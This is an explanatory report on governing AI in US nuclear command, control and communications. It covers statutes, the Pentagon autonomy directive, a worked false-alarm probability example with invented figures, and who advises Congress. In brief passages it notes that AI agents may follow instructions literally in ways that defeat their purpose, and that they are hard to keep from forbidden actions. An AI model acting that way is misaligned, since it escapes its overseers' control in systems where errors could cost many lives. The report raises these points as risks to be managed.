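# Which Experts Should Inform Rules on AI in Nuclear Weapons

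## What rules govern AI in nuclear weapons, and how does expert advice reach them?

Nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals, along with the sensors, computers and communication links that leaders use to control the weapons. Legislators as well as engineers are now considering how much artificial intelligence (AI) to allow in those systems. In the United States, where statutes and bills are public, the rules so far consist of a short passage of law, a Pentagon directive under revision, a nonbinding understanding with China and a pending bill. They are hard to judge without knowing something about how the nuclear system works and what people mean by AI inside it.

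### How a warning reaches the president

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, including the decision to use them. NC3 is the sensors, networks, software and procedures through which leaders exercise that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions of NC2: monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, managing the forces (training, maintenance, supply) and directing them once a decision is made.

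*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) says in one place that the American network has over 200 programs and in another that it has over 250. The paper comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. Shanahan points out that many conventional sensors and networks outside the nuclear system also feed into it. All this equipment serves a requirement that specialists call always/never. The weapons must be ready whenever the president orders their use, and nobody must be able to use them without that order.

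When a missile is launched from a foreign silo, satellites detect the heat of its engine in infrared, and radars pick it up later in its flight. The United States already processes both streams of data with a high degree of automation, according to a background paper by Austin Long, a nuclear analyst at MIT and a former Joint Staff official, for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Rana Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) says that operators still interpret the incoming information and assess the threat. They have to tell an attack from a test launch or a faulty sensor.

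If the warning still appears credible after that scrutiny, military leaders confer with the president, who can consult the Nuclear Decision Handbook. This binder, better known as the Black Book, contains reference material for a decision under time pressure. An order to strike goes to the forces by landline or radio as an Emergency Action Message. Leaders may have only minutes for the whole process in a launch on warning, meaning one before the incoming missiles land. In other crises, Shanahan writes, they may have days or weeks.

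Machine-learning tools help the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency with the initial processing of satellite images, and Long notes that those images underlie much US targeting, nuclear and conventional. An option that a president considers in a crisis may therefore rest on images that software sorted months earlier. Machine learning is also moving toward use in missile warning. Agahi describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

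### What counts as AI

Four kinds of software are called AI, and they fail in different ways. Rule-based programs follow if/then statements that people wrote, so an engineer can often trace an error to a particular rule or a bad input. Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognize things, such as a missile launcher in a satellite photograph or an odd pattern in sensor data. They often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, which is a problem for nuclear weapons because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Generative models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, images or other media, and some of what they produce is false. Agents pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and they sometimes follow an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

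Public sources do not settle how much AI is already in NC3. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI was at work in early warning and signals processing. Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of AI. Even the Federation's own 2025 documents differ, with the summary of the workshop discussion counting rule-based programs as "classic AI" and the background paper generally reserving the term, in the nuclear context, for systems that learn from data. It was unclear from public reporting at the time whether generative models had entered NC3.

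The ambiguity would matter in a statute. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr which, once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, would enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership. Long describes it as an algorithmic way of delegating authority in advance, for a state that lacked a clear line of succession and had little trust between civilians and the military. Perimetr is rule-based, so if legislators banned AI from launch decisions but defined AI as software that learns, a modern version might be lawful.

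### Eight uses, from maintenance to launch

In February 2026 the Federation brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy, who sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups. The table lists these groups roughly in sequence, from work on the shop floor to the order to launch. Its last column combines the participants' views with Long's.

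| Function | What AI might do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict breakdowns | Low |
| Force management | Support training, logistics and deployments | Low |
| Research and development | Simulate the explosion, aging and safety of warheads | Lower |
| Communications | Route messages and restore broken links | Lower |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting | Disputed |
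| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor and intelligence data, including launch warnings | Disputed |
| Decision-making | Support conferences of leaders and advise the president | High to extreme |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier crisis communications to automated launch | Low to extreme |

Experts disagree about how risky it is to use AI in planning because they understand planning differently. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop placed planning and targeting among the riskier uses, since war plans depend on large amounts of data about an adversary, and that data may be theory rather than fact. Long considers planning one of the safer uses, arguing that machine learning already helps with targeting images and has caused no trouble so far. But he concedes that software that quickly generates new options could overload the people who must choose among them.

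The 2025 workshop listed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, but participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable warned that using AI to merge early-warning data could make an accidental error more likely. Long considers the danger of an AI false alarm small compared with the danger that the present semi-automated system already carries. He gives no false-alarm rates for either system, so this is an experienced insider's judgment, and a legislator could not check it from the public record.

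Long is more careful about decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarizes or recommends while a person formally decides. He imagines the Black Book changing in small steps. The same pages appear on a tablet, then in three-dimensional displays, then with links to other databases. Next, the software offers information the president seems to want but has not requested, and finally it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but probably moves toward riskier uses. A rule that requires only that a person make the decision would permit all of these steps.

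The kind of software matters as much as the job it does. Long would welcome AI agents for routine tasks like updating cryptographic keys. Shanahan thinks agents pose enormous risks to nuclear operations because their behavior is hard to predict, and because keeping them from doing forbidden things is far harder than directing them toward a task.

### The kinds of rule

A statute binds the executive branch until Congress changes it, but only to do what its text requires. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, carries most US rules on military AI. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives Congress's view of the benefits and dangers of AI in strategic deterrence and declares a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but it contains no test, deadline or penalty. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of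 the next NDAA would go further by prohibiting AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The next NDAA was still a bill as of December 8, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' print of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

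The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets testing requirements for autonomous weapons and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The directive dates from 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023. It is an internal Pentagon order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often wrongly say the directive requires a "human in the loop".

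The directive is also a poor fit for nuclear software. It concerns systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still take those words to describe drones and loitering munitions, and should also apply them to the software that directs such weapons. Even this broader reading would exclude programs that only warn or advise, which make up most of the nuclear uses in the table.

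President Trump ordered the current rewrite on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon until September 3 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also canceled National Security Memorandum 25, the previous policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. Executive rules can keep pace with the technology, which statutes seldom do, but a president can revoke them by signing an order.

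Political commitments on AI in nuclear weapons are not legally binding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, and four of the five major nuclear powers have made statements of this general kind. Drafts of such commitments can also lose provisions before publication. Shanahan recalls that a draft State Department declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

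In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution records the view of the states that voted for it but does not oblige them to act.

### How advice gets into a statute

The armed services committees of the House and Senate write most of the NDAA. Members introduce bills, and committee staff fold parts of them into a draft. The committee amends and approves the draft, and the two chambers then negotiate a common text for the president to sign. The decisive stage can be short. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the AI language that the Senate committee approved on June 10, 2026 came from a bill that two senators had introduced on June 8. An expert who wanted a different definition would have done best to reach the drafters before the bill became public.

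Experts advise Congress publicly through hearings. The committee chooses the witnesses, who submit written statements and answer questions on the record. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Such a statement is a public commitment, but people drafting rules learn little from it about which programs the commander has in mind, and he could hardly name them in an open session.

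Much more advice passes through committee staff, who meet outside groups, read their papers and sometimes accept their wording. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, urges Congress to write safeguards into the 2027 NDAA. Advice is also exchanged in person at roundtables, such as the Federation's in February 2026, where a senator and a representative gave their views. These contacts leave little public record, so it is hard to tell later whose advice had an effect.

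Congress can also create a standing advisory committee of outside experts that a government body formally consults, or a temporary commission with a fixed task, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same promise from Russia and China. The commission presented the human-only rule as existing policy, so it was asking for a public declaration rather than a new restraint.

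When legislators lack facts, they can order the Pentagon or an independent body to study a question and report by a set date, in time for a later bill. The Senate committee's 2027 draft would also create a permanent repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The quality of that evidence would depend on the people who collect it, most of whom would work for the department that fields the systems.

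Congress receives secret information in classified briefings, where officials speak to members and to staff with security clearances. These briefings cover the details that matter most for a nuclear rule: what a warning program does, how often it errs, and what a commander sees on the screen. Outside scientists without clearances cannot attend, so they cannot point out mistakes. The Federation's 2025 workshop was unclassified, and its participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3, but they could not tell whether a classified process existed.

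None of these routes leads directly into a Pentagon directive. The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 names no outside body that the secretary must consult, although the president calls elsewhere in the White House memorandum for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. Members of Congress can put pressure on the secretary from outside the process. One week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the secretary what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

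### Two communities that rarely meet

Whatever route it takes, the advice tends to come from people who understand either AI or nuclear weapons, but not both. Participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable said repeatedly that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules. AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations, command arrangements and crisis decisions to foresee how their systems might behave there. Several speakers called this a translation problem between groups that do not share a language, assumptions or incentives.

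This is the impression of an invited audience at an event partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but it is plausible. The Federation's writers had noted a year earlier that both communities are small and rely on highly specialized technical knowledge, much of it secret on the nuclear side. Private companies build the leading models, mostly outside government, so the state has no workforce of its own that combines AI and nuclear expertise as the weapons laboratories once combined physics and engineering. Nuclear specialists also cannot be sure where their own subject ends. Shanahan warns that AI in an ordinary intelligence or surveillance system may shape what nuclear decision-makers believe about a crisis without their knowing it is there.

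## What must the authors of such a rule know, and who knows it?

A legislature might plausibly pass the rule "AI may assist early warning if a person decides." It combines two positions of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, its human-only rule for nuclear use and its recommendation that AI help with "early warning, early launch detection, and multi-sensor fusion" (quoted in Tamburrini, 2023). Whether the combined rule would make a mistaken launch less likely depends on facts that no single profession has.

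### One rule, seven professions

| Question behind the rule | Who can best answer it | How they find out |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model fail, and on what data? | Model developers | Tests on unfamiliar data, deliberate attacks on the model |
| How often do satellites and radars miss a launch, or report one that never happened? | Sensor engineers | Physics, test launches, records of quiet days |
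| What reaches the duty officer's screen, and how long does the officer have? | Nuclear operators | Shifts and exercises |
| Does someone who sees the model's verdict still judge independently? | Human-factors psychologists | Experiments on trained people |
| How likely is an attack now, and what would it look like? | Intelligence and deterrence analysts | Intelligence, history, strategic theory |
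| What do "assist" and "decides" require, and who answers for a breach? | Lawyers | Statutes, treaties, past cases |
| Would other nuclear states believe the rule, or copy it? | Diplomats | Negotiations and private talks |

These experts have trouble with one another partly because they rely on different kinds of evidence, as the last column shows. A developer trusts a result that holds on data the model has never seen, while an operator trusts a procedure that has worked through many night shifts. A deterrence analyst often has nothing to test a claim against, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

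Some of the necessary knowledge is also divided among professions. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, who then directed the federation's global risk program, imagines two ways of displaying the same kind of intelligence. One is a green box reading "missile fueling identified", and the other is a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected". A developer might score both as correct detections. A psychologist would expect them to lead to different decisions, and an operator would know which one requires the officer to make a phone call.

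Operators also know about checks that design documents don't mention. A scenario in War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, describes a sergeant at a Colorado base who compares every missile alarm with his sensor's settings and raw data. Then the base gets new sensors and machine-learning tools to manage the growing flow of information, and a different kind of warning appears on his screen. His check works only if the raw data still reach him, and a legislator who had never met such a sergeant would be unlikely to think of requiring that.

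### What an alarm is worth

The professions depend on one another most clearly when someone tries to work out what an alarm means. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose satellites watch for missile launches in successive periods of equal length, and the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 100,000. The satellites raise the alarm in 99% of periods with an attack and raise a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one.

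When an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%, even though the satellites detect 99% of attacks. If an attack comes in 100 of ten million periods, the satellites detect 99 of the attacks. They also produce false alarms in 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 periods, or about 10,000 times. So only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real.

If a radar with the same error rates is added, and its mistakes are unrelated to the satellites', it will confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and repeat only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. Of the 108 alarms raised by both systems, 98 are real, so the chance of an attack when both raise an alarm rises to about 91%.

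Finally, suppose that a single AI model processes both feeds before the officer sees them, and that whatever causes a false alarm from the satellite data also causes one from the radar data. The officer sees two sensors in agreement, as before, but the chance of a real attack is still near 1%.

The same result follows from a short formula. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the satellite alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which takes them from 1 in 99,999 to about 0.0099. An independent radar alarm multiplies them by 990 again, to about 9.8, or 91%. If the radar's errors are linked to the satellites', the divisor in that last step has to be the share of false satellite alarms that the radar repeats. Even a weak link does a lot of damage:

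| Share of false satellite alarms that the radar repeats | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% (every error shared) | 1% |

Sensor engineers supply the detection and false-alarm rates of each instrument. Intelligence and deterrence analysts estimate the chance of an attack before any alarm, which changes over time. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000, a single satellite alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack. Model developers have to estimate how often the software makes the same mistake on both feeds, and they need sensor engineers to tell them what dust, sunlight or a damaged cable does to each signal. Operators know whether the feeds reach the officer separately. Psychologists can find out whether an officer who is told that an alarm means a 1% chance of attack acts as if the chance is 1%. The work of lawyers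 and diplomats helps determine what the officer may do about the alarm and what an adversary assumes the officer will do.

Independence is the assumption people most easily overlook, because no profession is responsible for checking it. The sensor engineers can correctly report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the satellites and 0.1% for the radar, and the developers can correctly report that their model catches 99% of simulated launches. The mistake comes when somebody multiplies these figures together as if they were independent. The nine-word rule doesn't prevent this, because a person still makes the decision.

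American practice has long reflected this arithmetic. According to another article in War on the Rocks, the US warning system relies on "dual phenomenology", in which two kinds of sensor look for different physical signs of a missile, such as its heat and its radar reflection. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's warning system probably lacks this safeguard and that its planners prefer technical remedies for false alarms to political ones that would slow their reaction. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, they point out that a command center can cross-check two sensors only if it can tell which data came from which. Chinese specialists have instead prioritized the speed and accuracy of systems that merge sensor data, often with machine learning. This is an inference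 about a secret program, but the design it describes is the one in the last row of the table.

In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long argues that AI could combine infrared and radar readings with records of earlier launches and fresh intelligence on an adversary's readiness or submarine patrols. A good model might therefore make fewer mistakes than either sensor does now. But in the invented example, two independent sensors give a false double alarm once in a million periods, so a model that replaced them with a single verdict would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million to be as reliable. To show this with ordinary statistical confidence, engineers would have to run it through about three million quiet periods without a false alarm. Analysts could also count the same evidence twice. If the model has already allowed for the adversary's readiness, and an analyst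 then cites the tense political situation as a further reason to believe its alarm, the officer will be too confident.

AI might do more good as an additional check. The War on the Rocks article on dual phenomenology considers an algorithm that gives leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false, and so a reason to hold back. If such a program used its own data and did not alter the original feeds, it would add evidence without making the sensors less independent. The rule permits both designs because both count as "assistance".

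In the best-known false alarm, one officer combined a deterrence analyst's knowledge with an engineer's. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an American attack with only five missiles improbable, according to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, which is a deterrence analyst's reason for doubt. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts, which is an engineer's reason to suspect a high false-alarm rate. The alarm was in fact caused by unusual sunbeams passing through clouds. Chatham House worries that a false alarm from a neural network could be more dangerous because its reasoning is so hard to explain. Petrov, however, could doubt the alarm without an explanation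 of the fault because he knew how immature the system was and what an attack should look like, and a modern officer could be taught both.

### Two meetings in Washington

The Federation of American Scientists has twice brought together several of these professions. Its February 2025 workshop had 30 participants from Congress, the executive branch, universities, think tanks, funders and the national security community. Its February 2026 roundtable was about twice as large and also included people from industry. The complaint that policymakers and developers need a translator comes from the roundtable, perhaps because more policymakers and developers attended it.

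Participants in 2026 described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality is weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job. They wanted engineers and operators to take part in repeated testing that evaluates the person and the model as a team. In the invented example, this means measuring how often the officer and the software together mistake a quiet day for an attack. Neither a developer nor a psychologist could measure this alone, because the developer has no officers to test and the psychologist has no warning system.

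Participants in the 2025 workshop spent more time on what AI was supposed to achieve. One hoped-for benefit was more time for the president to decide, but they noted that governments can gain time in other ways, some possibly less risky. They also feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions instead. A panelist in 2026 argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because communication through human channels is slower and more restrained. If that is right, a diplomat may see harm in a change that a sensor engineer considers an improvement, and a committee that heard only from the engineer would not learn of the diplomat's concern.

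Wolfsthal says arguments about nuclear weapons tend to be "theological", with people taking the side they always take, and become more constructive when they focus on specific applications. The 2026 participants also called specificity a tool of governance. Maintenance supports this view, since both skeptics and enthusiasts accept AI there. Specificity helped less with early warning, where Long and the 2026 participants discussed the same function, merging sensor data, but still disagreed, and being specific could not supply the missing error rates.

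The two summaries are useful evidence of what informed people in Washington find difficult, but neither meeting was designed to measure anything. The Federation's staff wrote the policy options, including proposals for regular contact between the groups, and did not ask participants to endorse them.

### Do these experts form a community?

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. Officials turn to such networks when they are unsure how a physical or social process works and what their own actions would lead to. The experts' interpretations can then shape what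 a government takes its interests to be.

By this definition, the people who advise on AI in nuclear weapons are not yet one community. They share a value, since nobody in the debate wants an accidental nuclear war, and many support some form of human control. But their causal beliefs differ, as the dispute over merged warning data shows, and their standards of proof differ even more. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast arms control and AI using a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts on either side could check the reading. AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers have methods for studying what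 happens inside neural networks, but none produces results that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in closing this gap together with arms control experts. In effect, they are proposing a new epistemic community like the one Adler (1992) describes in *The emergence of cooperation*. In his account, American specialists developed the theory of nuclear arms control, the US government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The specialists included physicists from the wartime laboratories and economists trained in game theory. Some changed their minds during the work. Jerome Wiesner, the staff director of a 1957 government study of American defenses, came away convinced that no defense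 could really protect the population in a nuclear war, and turned to disarmament.

Adler found that this community was a group of factions that agreed on enough to oppose their rivals. AI researchers and nuclear planners could therefore unite without agreeing on everything. But the arms controllers worked from abstract models, with no nuclear war to study, and most senior officers thought their theories odd. Their influence shows that a well-organized group can supply a government with its assumptions, but not that those assumptions were correct. A united community of AI and nuclear experts could be equally persuasive about a false-alarm rate that nobody had measured.

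Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later researchers applied the idea of epistemic communities narrowly to groups of scientists, although Haas had not limited it to them. A committee that made the same mistake would invite physicists and computer scientists and leave out warning officers, lawyers and diplomats. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* applies the idea to military AI and concludes that organized experts can help bring about arms control. It also argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from a system's complexity even when every part works as intended, and that promises of meaningful human control are therefore largely inadequate. The model in the invented example could cause such an accident by reaching a wrong conclusion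 even though the sensors were accurate and the officer was attentive.

### Discussing a field and practicing it

Professions can share knowledge without merging. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with those who do it. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, is the standard example. According to a review in American Scientist, he spent so long among physicists searching for gravitational waves that he could pass for an expert in conversation, though he could not run the experiments or do the mathematics.

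In Collins and Evans's main case, radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident landed on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage their sheep. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on those hills, and the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributors in their own right. They add that only one side needs to learn the other's language to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and that the side that has learned it is responsible for combining them.

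The practical question is whether AI developers should learn about nuclear weapons or nuclear specialists should learn about AI. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, which secrecy makes difficult for a developer without a clearance. But a warning officer can read published AI research and talk to the people who wrote it. Teaching some nuclear specialists about AI models would probably be quicker than clearing large numbers of developers, though knowledge of models goes out of date within months. A third possibility is a professional go-between. Collins and Evans think such a person must converse competently in both fields and have some of the skill of a teacher or a journalist.

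A good translator with interactional expertise could explain to a committee why linked errors are dangerous, ask the right question and recognize an evasive answer. But only people who can run the model on real sensor data could say how often the errors are linked, so a committee that mistook its translators for contributors would lack that estimate.

Collins and Evans also suggest a way to judge confident witnesses. Scientists directly involved in a dispute hear every counterargument and are slow to become certain, while colleagues one step away read simplified accounts and become certain sooner. They call this "distance lends enchantment". In their view, scientists speaking outside their specialty have no more technical authority than other citizens, so a famous AI researcher deserves no special hearing on deterrence, nor does a general on neural networks. Long judges that AI would add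 only modestly to the false-alarm risk. His time at the Joint Staff gives weight to his view of the existing system, but his view of how a machine-learning model would fail needs support from people who build such models.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Whether a 1% chance of attack is reason enough to wake the president depends on how bad one thinks a needless alert is compared with a late one, and no calculation can settle that. Technical settings also involve such judgments. Suppose that engineers in the invented example could adjust the satellites so that false alarms fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, while detection fell from 99% to 95%. A single alarm would then mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%, but the satellites would miss five attacks in a hundred instead of one. Two people who accept all these figures could still disagree about the change, because someone who mainly fears a surprise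 attack would keep the old setting, while someone who mainly fears an accidental war would choose the new one.

Collins and Evans would divide the decision into a technical part and a political part. People have a say in the technical part because of what they know. They have a say in the political part because they are citizens or because the outcome affects them, and an engineer's view counts for no more there than anyone else's. The detection rates are a technical matter, and the choice of setting is a political one. In practice, a contractor or a program office may choose the setting alone because the choice looks like engineering.

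The case for hearing the public starts from the fact that most of those killed in a nuclear war would be ordinary people, including people in countries with no nuclear weapons and no voice in the US Congress. Jasanoff argues in *Technologies of Humility* that experts' predictions need to be supplemented by a disciplined way of examining what remains uncertain. It would cover how people frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how harms and benefits are distributed, and how a society learns from experience. Affected people know something about all of these. Public pressure has also changed nuclear policy. In the 1950s, protest over radioactive fallout helped push the Eisenhower administration toward talks on nuclear testing, which had not naturally appealed to the president.

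Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, have a strong claim to be heard on what risk is tolerable because the weapons have harmed them. They also have relevant knowledge. They have seen what happens to the injured when the hospitals are gone, and how illness and fear continue for decades. Like the Cumbrian farmers, they are experts by experience. Their knowledge bears directly on how heavily to weigh a mistaken launch, but not on technical questions such as false-alarm rates or sensor fusion.

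People can be wrong about how a warning system works and still know how much danger they are willing to live with. Long has a point about the technical side when he complains that films such as *WarGames* and *Terminator* have shaped popular ideas of AI and nuclear weapons and don't help people understand the real thing. A defender of deterrence might add that testimony about the bombings is vivid, while nobody can describe from experience any wars that nuclear weapons prevented, which is a reason to hear deterrence analysts as well. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government that published its exact alarm settings would help an adversary plan an attack. The public can therefore debate the principle, such as whether to accept more missed warnings for fewer false ones, but probably not the settings themselves.

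A deeper objection is that facts and values do not separate so neatly. Wynne, who did the original research on the Cumbrian farmers, argues in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008) that Collins and Evans misunderstand what such conflicts are about. He argues that citizens often dispute the experts' choice of question, and officials treat this as ignorance of the answer. Once an institution has defined an issue as one of risk, it can only explain disagreement by assuming the public has misunderstood the science. Sociologists still dispute Collins and Evans's theory, and Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) list three clear disagreements with a recent group of critics.

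Wynne's point applies to the invented example, which assumes that leaders may launch on warning. If a state instead waited until it had confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory, a false satellite alarm would matter far less, whatever software processed it. The 2025 workshop came close to this point when it recommended comparing AI with changes in doctrine. Its summary also suggested that the debate would win broader political support if advocates talked less about ethical dilemmas and more about AI's fallibility. That may be good tactics, but it narrows the question. If all the objections are about errors, a sufficiently accurate model would remove them, and people who believe that no machine should have a part in such a decision would have no objection left to make. Legislators can keep the distinction between facts and values and still meet much of Wynne's objection by letting citizens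 and survivors comment on the questions before technical witnesses answer them.

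## Who has been consulted so far?

The US Congress, the British House of Lords and the United Nations General Assembly have all considered AI in nuclear weapons since 2023. The Lords published transcripts of its hearings, so anyone can check who spoke and what they said. Congress has come closer to binding law, but much of the evidence about its advisers comes from the advisers themselves, who have an interest in claiming influence.

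### The making of Section 1638

*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* is a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1638. Encode says it worked with the offices of both armed services committees and helped develop key aspects of the provision. It also claims to have led a coalition of former defense officials, former National Security Council staff, AI safety researchers, arms control experts and civil society organizations. It credits Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs with championing the measure.

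The release doesn't list the coalition's members or the dates of any meetings, so outsiders can't check the claim directly, but part of the story fits other evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, Markey and Lieu sought a legal ban on AI launch decisions in 2023 with Representatives Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican. So two of Encode's three champions had their own proposal before Section 1638 became law. Encode may well have helped with the wording and found people to vouch for it, but it didn't have to persuade Markey and Lieu that the subject mattered.

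Encode exaggerates twice in its release. It says the measure ensures human control, but Section 1638 only declares a policy. It also calls the measure the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, although the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had described the human-only rule as existing policy in 2021. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, claims only that there had been no law on the subject, which is easier to defend. The release is therefore weak evidence of how much Encode's meetings with committee staff changed, though the exaggerations don't show that Encode invented those meetings.

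Encode's list is strong on policy and arms control. It does not mention sensor engineers, serving warning officers, psychologists or AI companies, though some of the former defense officials may once have worked in nuclear operations. A coalition like this could advise well on what Congress should declare, but would have more trouble specifying what a warning officer needs to see on the screen. Section 1638 sets no requirements for what officers see.

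Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, makes a similar claim about the following year's act. It says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of a provision that has senior defense officials track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. ARI gives the section numbers of both versions, so readers could compare them with the final law and with anything the group had proposed beforehand. Federal lobbying reports provide a little more evidence, since organizations that employ lobbyists have to list the bills they worked on and the chambers they contacted, though not the wording they suggested.

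### Five bills in 2026

Members of Congress introduced five bills on military AI in 2026. The Arms Control Association attributes them to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy, including its dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff each proposed one, Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam worked together on a fourth, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the fifth. All seven are Democrats. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defense.

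| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Gillibrand introduces her bill |
| June 5 | The House Armed Services Committee approves its draft of the defense act; the president orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| June 8 | Coons and Reed introduce their bill; Senate subcommittees start work on the defense act |
| June 10 | The Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its draft |
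| July 22 | The House passes its bill |
| October | Business and policy groups publish advice on the act |
| December 8 | Both chambers release new versions |

The Senate committee mostly used the Coons-Reed text, with substantial portions of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The Republican majority accepted this combined language into the base text, the draft to which members propose amendments. Committee staff had probably seen the Coons-Reed wording before Coons and Reed introduced their bill, since the subcommittees began work that same day.

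The next stage was also mostly private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, six of the seven Senate subcommittees, all but personnel, prepared their parts of the act in closed session. Closed sessions let members discuss secret programs, but they also prevent outsiders from learning why the committee's draft includes the launch ban and omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Nuclear planners may have given the committee a good argument against the targeting ban. The committee may also have dropped it because Republicans objected or because nobody with influence pressed for it.

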